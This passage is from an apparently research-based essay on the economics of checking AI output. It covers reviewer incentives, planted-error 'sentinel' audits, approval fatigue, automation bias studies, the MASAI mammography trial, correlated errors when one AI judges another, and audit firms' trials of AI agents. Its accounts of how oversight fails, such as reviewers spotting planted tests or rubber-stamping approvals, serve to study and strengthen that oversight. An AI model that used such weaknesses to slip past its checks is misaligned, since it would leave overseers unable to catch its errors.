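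Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. The formula above simplifies the problem by treating checking as all or nothing. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) let effort vary and find the same pattern. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. They treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

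According to Knowledge at Wharton, the research suggests that a rational firm may delay adopting advanced AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The last option has a precedent in work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, who were concerned, according to Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, that giving AI too much authority makes people put in less effort. In a competitive market, however, a firm that delays or chooses a weaker system gives up savings that its rivals keep. This makes relying on AI alone more attractive. It also makes it more likely that a firm will keep its reviewers but they will stop reading, an outcome nobody chooses.

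One restrictive assumption behind the $1,250 bonus is that the firm can reward people but not fine them. If it could fine a reviewer $1,250 for each missed error, a careful reviewer would expect to lose 25 cents a case, and a fee of $1.25 a case would cover both the effort and the expected fines. Few employees would accept such fines. The threat of dismissal works similarly, but an employee can't lose more than the job is worth.

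The firm could also pay the reviewer a bonus for a clean record over many cases. With an AI error rate of 0.1%, the chance of no errors remaining in 1,000 cases is 82% if the reviewer checks them all and 37% if the reviewer checks none. A bonus of about $2,220 would make the $1,000 of effort worthwhile for the reviewer, at an expected cost to the firm of $1.82 a case. Yin and colleagues prove that the cost of any pay rule based only on accuracy grows without limit as AI errors disappear. But their proof requires one fixed rule to work at every error rate, whereas a firm could count more cases towards each bonus as its AI improved.

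Both remedies require the firm to find out which cases were wrong. A manufacturer may learn this when parts fail, but a bank that closes an alert about a real launderer may never find out, and would then pay the bonus anyway.

### Delegating without checking

Reviewers can stop checking even if they have no bias towards the AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work it out themselves. They work it out only if this raises their chance of being right by more than the cost of the effort divided by the stakes. The stakes are the difference between the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort costs 10 and the stakes are 100, the threshold is 10 percentage points, so a person who would be nine points more accurate than the AI still accepts its answer.

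*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%, but mistakes hurt the employer more than the worker. By the paper's formulas, a worker who is poor at spotting AI errors does the task by hand if that takes 1.3 units of effort, and the employer gets a value of 7.1. If it takes 1.5 units, the worker delegates everything unchecked and the employer gets 4.9. The change is abrupt because, in this model, if delegating one task is worthwhile for the worker, delegating all of them is too. A second worker who also needs 1.5 units of effort but is much better at spotting errors would delegate and check, and the employer would get 7.6, more than it gets when the first worker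 does the task by hand.

A firm may respond by giving up on careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Suppose good output is worth 100 to the firm. Careful work always produces it and takes 10 in effort, while careless work produces it 80% of the time and takes 6. To make care worthwhile for the worker, the firm must pay 20 for good output. It then keeps 80, which is better than paying 6 for careless work and keeping 74. Now suppose AI cuts the effort to 9 for careful work and 2 for careless work. The wage needed for careful work rises to 35, so the firm switches to careless work, pays 2 and keeps 78. The worker's gain after effort falls from 10 to zero, and the firm is worse off too. Workers may still adopt the AI on their own, since it saves them effort under their existing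 contracts.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a related effect in finance, where better AI makes a shirking worker's project more likely to succeed. Fahn and colleagues draw their assumption about effort from studies of tasks such as writing and customer support. Compliance work could differ, for example if AI saves investigators most of the time they spend collecting records and so makes careful work much easier.

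The numbers in these models are also mostly assumptions. An effort cost of $1 corresponds to 72 seconds of work at $50 an hour, which is how long the investigator who closes 400 cases a day spends on each one. For a review that took an hour, the bonus at an error rate of 0.1% would be $62,500. No bank would pay that, and professional pride may lead a salaried reviewer to check anyway. According to Knowledge at Wharton, professional norms alone probably can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but their effect has to be measured in real workplaces rather than derived from a model.

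Reviewers may also misjudge the AI, a possibility that *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines. A reviewer who thinks the AI errs ten times as often as it does will expect ten times the benefit from checking. This caution may fade, though. In the model in Meng's *Cognitive Debt* (2026), people lower their estimate of the risk after every period without a visible failure. If each month without one cut the estimate by 10%, the estimate would fall by about 72% in a year.

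### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel auditing, a way to keep reviewers alert that doesn't depend on how often the AI fails. The firm replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one in a small share of cases and pays a bonus to reviewers who correct it. Reviewers know the share but not which cases the firm has altered, so they have to check every case.

If the firm plants errors in a share s of cases, checking is worthwhile when

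bonus ≥ c/(sq).

If 5% of cases contain a planted error and the other figures stay the same, a bonus of $25 is enough. The firm pays it in 4% of cases, so the expected cost is $1 a case, plus the cost of preparing the planted errors. These amounts are the same whether the AI itself fails once in ten cases or once in a million.

The firm can make these test cases by altering the AI's output or by reusing past mistakes that people corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce in large numbers but may look artificial. Past mistakes look natural, but because someone had to notice them, they give reviewers little practice with the kinds of errors that everyone misses.

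If reviewers can recognise every planted error at a glance, they will check nothing else and the scheme fails. Yin and colleagues show that the scheme is damaged less when reviewers only suspect which cases are tests, because they still have some reason to check an ordinary case that might be one. Yin and colleagues also assume that the firm knows the right answer to each test case and that reviewers respond to the bonus as predicted.

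The experiments cover the statistical side of the proposal. One used survey data on Americans' approval of politicians' messages after the 2020 election to simulate a project that pays people to check an AI's labels. The combination of planting errors and choosing which cases to label cut the budget needed for an equally precise estimate by about 80%, and by about 70% in a similar exercise with protein data. The method still beat competing methods when the simulated reviewers responded only 25–75% as strongly to bonuses as the firm expected. But no real person reviewed anything, so the results cannot show whether bank investigators would stay alert or learn to spot the tests.

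Planted errors could keep a firm's reviewers attentive, at a price the firm might well accept. But the firm would still be tempted to drop human review, because a rival without reviewers pays neither their salaries nor their bonuses.

### Checking fewer cases

Checking becomes much cheaper if the AI's errors are predictable. Suppose an AI with an overall error rate of 0.1% makes 90% of its errors in the 1% of cases it marks as uncertain. The error rate in those cases is 9%, so the bonus needed to make checking them worthwhile falls from $1,250 to about $14. By reviewing only those cases, the firm catches 72% of all errors. The contracting paradox is therefore much weaker for an AI that flags the cases where it is likely to be wrong.

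In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, and that the best policy was to automate the confident cases and send people the uncertain ones. They also found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Another drawback of keeping people involved is therefore that they may ignore a good system.

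Holstein and colleagues tested targeted bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to work out the answer themselves. A third earned 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p for working it out when the AI's confidence was low. Accuracy in the three groups was 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%, respectively. Offering the extra payment on every image encouraged people to claim to solve an image themselves and then submit the AI's answer. Where people tended to be better than the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%.

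The overall differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The paper reports them as statistically significant after weighting some participants more than others, but in a simple comparison of groups of 60, gaps that small could easily be chance. The AI in this experiment also failed often, so the results are weak evidence about attention when errors are rare.

Targeting works only if the AI is less confident in the cases it is more likely to get wrong. A launderer who learns what makes a customer look ordinary will try to look that way to avoid review. A firm can guard against this by also checking a random sample of the confident cases, as Bank B did. Such a sample is likely to reveal a large failure but gives only a rough estimate of a small error rate. If a perfect reviewer finds no errors in a sample of 1,000, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, three times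 the rate in the example. The people who check the sample may also stop reading carefully if they almost never find an error.

### Work that costs too much to verify

Even a conscientious reviewer may cost more than the firm is willing to pay. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost to verify, which is what it costs a person to establish whether an AI output is right, is

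wage × feedback time / experience.

Feedback time is how long a mistake takes to show, from milliseconds for code that fails to compile to years for a bad investment. Experts can often foresee how something will turn out, which lowers the cost of checking, but their higher wages may cancel the saving.

In the model, a firm automates a task when AI costs less than the human wage, and verifies the result when its budget for verification allows. Catalini and colleagues call tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect firms to use AI there anyway because, as in the opening game, each firm counts only its own share of the harm. If verification costs more than that share but less than the total harm it would prevent, the firm rationally skips it, and others bear the rest of the loss.

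Catalini and colleagues measure the general problem by the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. The gap can understate the risk because some of the tasks people can afford to verify may not be ones AI can do cheaply. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to verify 50%, so the gap is ten percentage points. If only 35% of tasks are both cheap to automate and affordable to verify, then another 25% are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and use the gap as a rough gauge.

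They argue that the gap will widen because computing power grows faster than human experience. Better tools could slow this by condensing an AI's behaviour into something an expert can read quickly. In the model, any verification that a firm turns into an automatic test also counts as ordinary automated work. By definition, people are then left with only the verification that no test covers, and that could shrink to very little.

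Firms can also use one AI to check another. If the second catches 90% of the first one's errors, an error rate of 1% falls to 0.1%. If half the errors come from blind spots that the two systems share, the rate falls only to 0.55%. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared blind spots are a severe problem but don't measure them. Even with these blind spots, the second system catches more errors than a person who approves everything without reading it.

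The formal model explains why a firm would leave some work unverified, but it does not show that competition shrinks the verification budget, because it takes wages and that budget as given.

### Where future checkers come from

Verification also becomes more expensive if experienced people become scarce. Investigators learn what a suspicious file looks like by working through hundreds of ordinary ones, and AI takes over this routine work first. Catalini and colleagues call the result the "Missing Junior Loop". In their simplified equation, experience grows with routine work and simulated practice, and a fixed fraction of it fades each year. If 10% fades each year and the amount of practice suddenly halves, the stock of experience will eventually halve too, but after five years it will still be at 80% of its old level. The firm therefore saves on junior salaries long before it runs short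 of senior reviewers.

Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI as evidence that the loop has begun to break. That figure doesn't measure how much skill the missing recruits would have acquired or whether they would have become good checkers.

Firms share the supply of experienced checkers because people change jobs. An investigator who learns the work at one bank may later join a rival, an audit firm or a regulator. Suppose training a recruit costs a bank 50 and produces skill worth 80 to whoever employs her. If half the recruits leave after training, the bank recovers an average of 40 per recruit, so it has no reason to train anyone, even though employers as a whole would gain 30 from each recruit.

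Juniors have traditionally helped pay for their training by accepting low pay while they learn. If a junior's routine work is worth $45,000 a year and her training costs $15,000, an employer can pay her $30,000 and break even. If AI reduces the value of that work to $5,000, she would have to pay the employer $10,000 for it to break even. Some people pay for professional education, but many could not afford this.

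Meng makes a similar argument about individuals. Each person who relies too heavily on AI slightly reduces society's capacity to verify it, because that capacity depends on how many people can still reason without AI. The paper is preliminary and purely theoretical.

AI may also make training cheaper. Catalini and colleagues expect realistic simulations to replace some of the lost practice, and a bank's collection of past AI mistakes could serve as both teaching material and a source of planted errors. Someone still has to pay for recruits' practice time, and each firm would rather hire people a competitor trained. Whether that justifies a joint training scheme depends on how long experienced people keep catching errors that AI misses. If AI becomes the better checker, it may be sensible to let the supply of human checkers shrink.

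## Whether human checks catch errors that AI misses

Keeping human checkers makes sense only if they catch errors that would otherwise get through. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful if she notices when it is wrong, but her skill doesn't help if she approves whatever it produces. Firms can also use a second AI system as the reviewer, so it increasingly matters whether people catch errors that both systems miss.

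### The case against human review

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms, and compares their demands with research on how people use such systems. Most of that research suggests that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. Green argues that requiring oversight then does harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe and lets the vendor and the agency shift the blame for errors onto the employee who operates it.

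*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) names this employee's position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a summary by EPIC, an ethnography organisation, the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. An investigator who approves a closure every 72 seconds is in this position, because her name is on the file if one of the customers turns out to be a launderer. A bank under cost pressure might therefore keep its human reviewers because they are useful to blame, even if they catch nothing.

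Reviewers also tire of approving requests from AI agents, which often stop to ask their users for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this "approval fatigue", in which users no longer pay close attention to what they approve. Crosman's *Another potential AI problem* (2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry that bored staff will miss the mistakes of models that are usually right.

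Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

AI can also be more thorough than a busy person. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Some noted that an AI reviewer had opened a paper's code and found faults in it, and one wrote that a human reviewer would not have checked the code.

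### How many errors reviewers catch

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic tests. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

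Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference to the share fixed. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code, so the gap doesn't show that a longer review would have caught the rest.

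A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If attention fades this quickly, a firm that plants errors to keep its reviewers alert would have to plant them often.

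Presenting an AI's work more clearly may not make people's checks much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

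Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three cases. That group listed the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the group whose advice had no added errors.

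The average understates the effect of the bad advice because it includes the three cases where the advice was sound. If the first group did as well as the second on those cases, it got only about 62% of the other three right. That would mean bad advice lowered accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points, though the physicians still reached the right diagnosis more often than not. Some may have done so by ignoring the AI, since only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

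The largest experiment in finance and hiring tested whether professionals would resist a biased system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 bank and human-resources staff in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. Some got recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that used both and strongly favoured men. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, even though the researchers had told them which kind they had.

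Participants may have noticed the bias but accepted it because they earned more if they chose applicants who performed well, and the biased models predicted performance more accurately in the researchers' own tests (about 92% against 85%). Whether or not they noticed it, the human check did not stop the discrimination. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab concluded in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone is not enough.

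Court filings provide evidence from outside the laboratory that professionals miss AI errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings that contained fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. Some came from people without a lawyer, so no professional had checked them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which both the lawyer and the trial judge missed invented precedents, and the judge relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. These cases don't show how often professionals miss AI errors, because nobody counts the fabricated citations that lawyers delete before filing.

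An AI could do part of the work of checking legal briefs. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from briefs and tested whether models could find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also counts false alarms, was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. A clerk who can look up a citation in a legal database can dismiss a false alarm quickly, so having an AI flag possible errors and a person check them could work well.

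Other research is more favourable to human reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found automation bias with studies that did not. Many of the studies that found bias had given online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work resembling their own jobs. Sterz and colleagues described the evidence up to 2024 as mixed. They cited cases in which operators caught a system's errors, but also critics who found little proof that people and AI together reliably make better decisions than either alone, partly because people sometimes overrule a system that is right.

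Reviewers in these experiments usually caught a substantial minority of the AI's errors, and sometimes most of them. That is far too few to promise that human review makes a system safe, but review could still be worth paying for where errors are expensive.

### What the Swedish screening trial supports

Breast screening provides stronger evidence because the radiologists were doing their normal work on real patients, and because missed cancers are usually discovered later. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening in which an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms that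 scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported the final results:

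| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than under double reading. It passed narrowly, with an estimated rate 12% lower and a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading was therefore not much worse on this measure and may have been better. AusDoc's headline, that AI "cuts" interval cancers, overstates the result.

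The gain in sensitivity is clearer, though it may exaggerate the benefit to patients. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Combined with the sensitivity figures, these numbers imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would have appeared at the next screening, and some might never have caused illness.

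AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. This is a good reason for a health service with too few radiologists to drop the second reading for most women. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method. According to AJMC, lead author Jessie Gommers said the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload.

The MASAI results don't justify dropping the only human reading. A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial doesn't show what happens when none does. It also can't separate the effect of the AI's scores from that of its marks, which may have helped the single radiologist do the work of two. Bank B went further than MASAI by closing 7% of its money-laundering alerts without an investigator. A bank that had two people read every alert would be more comparable, but it would still have no equivalent of interval cancers to reveal its misses.

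The control group also weakens the claim that people cannot stay alert for rare events. About seven in every thousand women had a cancer that was found at screening or diagnosed later, and two radiologists working without AI found almost three-quarters of these cancers. However, they were reading the images themselves, not approving a result that AI had already produced.

### When one AI checks another

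A firm that replaces its human reviewers with a second AI benefits only to the extent that the two systems make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

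Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models to judge which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91–93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

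If two judges each have an error rate p and their errors have a correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong about the same case is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two judges are each wrong in 8% of cases and their errors are uncorrelated, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases, so the second judge would catch 92% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 4.8% of cases, and the second judge catches only about 40% of the first one's mistakes.

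Adding more judges of the same kind helps little. By Hossain and colleagues' measure, six leading models carry as much independent evidence as 1.9 unrelated ones. Adding five small, openly available models, which were right only 66% of the time, raised that figure to 3.8. It also raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, because the small models made different mistakes. The three leading models from different companies did better by themselves, at 93.3%. With 400 test items, differences this small could be due to chance.

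Like the small models, human reviewers might be less accurate than the best AI but make different errors. If so, their judgment would be useful as one input among several, but letting them overrule the AI whenever they disagreed could do harm. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides some evidence that people's errors are more varied than those of AI models. On 568 forecasting questions, the average correlation between the errors of three models was 0.77, while earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. However, the models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and the human figures come from different questions.

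Other measurements are more favourable to AI reviewers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models at checking whether an agent's work met a list of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16% for research tasks and 21% for coding tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among different models was a better guide to the right answer than one model's review of its own candidate answers, even with a panel of strong models. How much a second AI adds seems to depend on the task, so a firm has to measure it on its own work.

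Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by one model. Two separate reviews by that model caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together caught 56.7%. The second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was different. The records of the same-model reviews also don't include the model's original output.

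Some errors also go undetected when a firm uses models from different suppliers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but did not reduce the shared errors that leave no contradiction for an automatic check to find. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) suggests that industry conventions are one likely source of such errors. In a small test, Claude found all five textbook programming bugs. When the code instead broke an industry convention, such as the correct way to estimate an interest rate between two known ones, AI reviewers found anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. An actuary or a trader might notice such an error at once. But a firm could also write the convention down for the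 AI, and would then need the expert only once.

None of this research tested whether people catch the errors that AI systems share. Correlated errors are a good reason to distrust a panel of similar models, but they support using human reviewers only if those reviewers form their own view. People who see an AI's answer before thinking about the case themselves are more likely to agree with it, so they are also more likely to share its errors.

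### Refusing, reporting and taking responsibility

Banks would have a reason to keep human investigators even if AI became better at catching errors. An investigator can refuse to close an alert on a valued customer, tell a regulator that her manager pressed her to close it, and later testify about it. A bank could program an AI to report suspicious instructions to the authorities, but it could also turn that feature off.

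The protection that employees provide against fraud depends on how many of them see it. Suppose that each employee who sees a fraud has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 64% with 20 such employees, but only about 10% with two. A firm that automates most of a department may therefore lose most of this protection, even if it keeps a few people in charge of the remaining checks. Dishonest managers benefit from this loss, so firms cannot be relied on to treat it as a drawback.

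Employees refuse less readily than this argument might suggest. In interviews after their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Only 13 people were interviewed, but the result will seem plausible to many people who have worked in a large organisation.

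Personal liability could strengthen an employee's resolve because, unlike software, an accountant who might lose her licence has a reason to refuse. Holding her liable is fair only if she could have prevented the harm. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she has the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation and control over her own actions. Someone who lacks one of these may be a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure she could not prevent, and punishing her will not make the next reviewer better at finding errors.

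### When a checkpoint earns its cost

A human check is worth its cost when the errors it removes, minus any it adds, would cost more than the review. Suppose that an AI gets 100 of 10,000 cases wrong and a second AI catches 60 of those errors. Human reviewers then check all 10,000 cases at $5 each. They catch 16 of the remaining 40 errors but also overturn four correct decisions, so the net gain is 12. The firm spends $50,000, or about $4,200 for each error avoided. If an error does $5,000 of harm, the check prevents $60,000 of harm and is worth having. But a firm that bears only a fifth of that harm would spend $50,000 to save $12,000, so it will drop the check. If the reviewers caught only four errors and still overturned four correct decisions, the check would have no net benefit.

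The four requirements of a checkpoint largely determine how many errors reviewers catch. Reviewers benefit most from information that the AI's account leaves out. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research in which AI-written clinical summaries contained invented material in 1.47% of cases and omitted something in 3.45%. A doctor who reads only the summary may spot an invention that makes no sense, but she has little chance of noticing an omission. She needs the patient's record, and preferably should form her own opinion before she sees the AI's.

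Reading the record takes time, so a firm that cannot afford to review every case properly does better to review fewer cases properly. MASAI did this by assigning a second radiologist only to the images with the highest risk score. Reviewers' skill also limits how many more errors they can catch with extra time. Even the advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed about four in ten silent defects, and a firm that saves money by giving reviews to beginners should expect to miss many more.

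A reviewer's rejection must constrain the system that carries out the decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action still goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next. If a payment leaves the bank while an investigator's objection waits in a queue, the review was only advisory. Investigators must also be able to object safely, or they will learn not to object.

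Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to publish evidence that people can do the oversight it plans. A firm could produce similar evidence by planting realistic errors and counting how many its reviewers stop and how many correct decisions they overturn. The results would show whether to give reviewers more time and better records, send them different cases, or stop paying for the check.

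## What firms are doing now in audit, compliance and quality assurance

Firms announce job cuts, new software and savings, but they rarely announce that people have stopped checking their work, so outsiders have to work out what happened to the checks. A firm may have removed a check, given each checker more to do, or only given its checkers better tools. It is also hard to tell whether competition caused a cut, since a firm with no rivals would still like to save money. Competition is to blame only if the firm would have cut less with fewer rivals.

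### A client demands a share of the savings

In the clearest example of competitive pressure, an audit firm was the customer. Grant Thornton UK audits KPMG International, which coordinates the national KPMG firms. In 2025 KPMG International told Grant Thornton to pass on the savings from AI and threatened to change auditors if the fee did not fall significantly, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*. The fee fell from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for 2025, a cut of 14%.

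AI may not account for the whole cut, because KPMG International also made arguments that didn't depend on AI. The firm argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton, after several years, knew them well enough to work faster.

A lower fee also doesn't show that Grant Thornton checked less. Suppose the audit used to cost the firm $330,000 to carry out. To keep the same profit after the fee cut, it would have to save $59,000, or 18% of its costs. If AI saved only $30,000, the firm would have to cover the other $29,000 by accepting less profit or by cutting work that staff would otherwise have done. Only cutting work would weaken the check, and the client might not notice.

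There is little sign of a price war in the wider market. A survey by the data company Ideagen Audit Analytics, published in November 2025, found that average audit fees had risen over the previous year in every European country but one. KPMG International told reporters that developing and running AI can add costs. But other companies could now make the same demand of their own auditors, and it would be awkward for KPMG to tell its clients that AI saves no money.

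### What audit firms measure

An auditor under pressure to cut its fee needs to know which work it can safely drop. The Financial Reporting Council's *Thematic Review* (2025) suggests that the largest British firms lacked good evidence for making that decision. The council, which regulates audit in the UK, examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC approve and monitor automated tools, such as software that searches a company's accounting entries for unusual patterns. All six firms tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it, but none formally monitored how their tools affected audit quality.

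The firms mainly monitored how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically to work out how many licences to buy. One firm reported usage against targets. Such targets encourage auditors to use a tool whether or not it helps them find errors.

The council published the review in June 2025, but the firms supplied their evidence in the second quarter of 2024. At that time they used generative AI only to assist staff, for example through chatbots, and not to assess risks or gather audit evidence. The review therefore provides little evidence about today's AI agents, on which the council issued guidance in March 2026. It also didn't cover Grant Thornton. A firm that doesn't measure quality may still be improving it. The finding matters because neither the firms nor their clients could have based a decision about AI on measured quality, although both could see the price.

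### KPMG's trial of AI agents

In 2026 KPMG tested whether AI could work through an entire audit. More than 100 agents examined the accounts of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies listed in London, while staff carried out the normal audit. Two partners, a director, senior managers and junior staff built the system in four months, according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. People set the agents' objectives, supplied information from earlier audits and reviewed the output. KPMG did not use the trial to sign off the company's accounts.

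In *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans* (Ingham, 2026), Cath Burnet, KPMG UK's head of audit, said the results from KPMG's AI agents agreed with the normal audit "in most cases". She said that in some areas the agents went deeper than the staff and asked better questions. They also made mistakes. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that an auditor had to step in when an agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents.

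The agents' audit supplemented the normal one, so the trial did not remove or reduce any checks. The trial is also weak evidence that KPMG could safely drop the normal audit, because the results are one executive's general impressions of her own firm's system on one set of accounts. The two audits could agree even if both had missed the same fraud. A better test would be to plant errors in a copy of the accounts and see whether each audit finds them.

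AI's most plausible advantage in auditing is that it can test every transaction, where auditors used to test a sample. Suppose a company's books contain ten false entries among 100,000. A random sample of 60 entries has only a 0.6% chance of including even one of them. Auditors do better than that by looking for suspicious entries, but they still leave most of the books unread. An AI that reads everything will come across all ten false entries, though it still has to recognise them. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the genuine entries, somebody has to sort through about 1,000 warnings, which takes 83 hours at five minutes each. The firm has a stronger check than before if it pays people to do this work, but it may not if it lets another AI agent dismiss the warnings.

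KPMG plans to extend its trial of AI in auditing to as many as 20 larger audits. Burnet cautioned that few companies have data clean enough for AI to work on at this scale. Kobie (2026) reports in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* that the system cannot yet handle thousands of audits. PwC has run similar tests. KPMG acknowledged that AI could save time but would not say whether clients would pay less.

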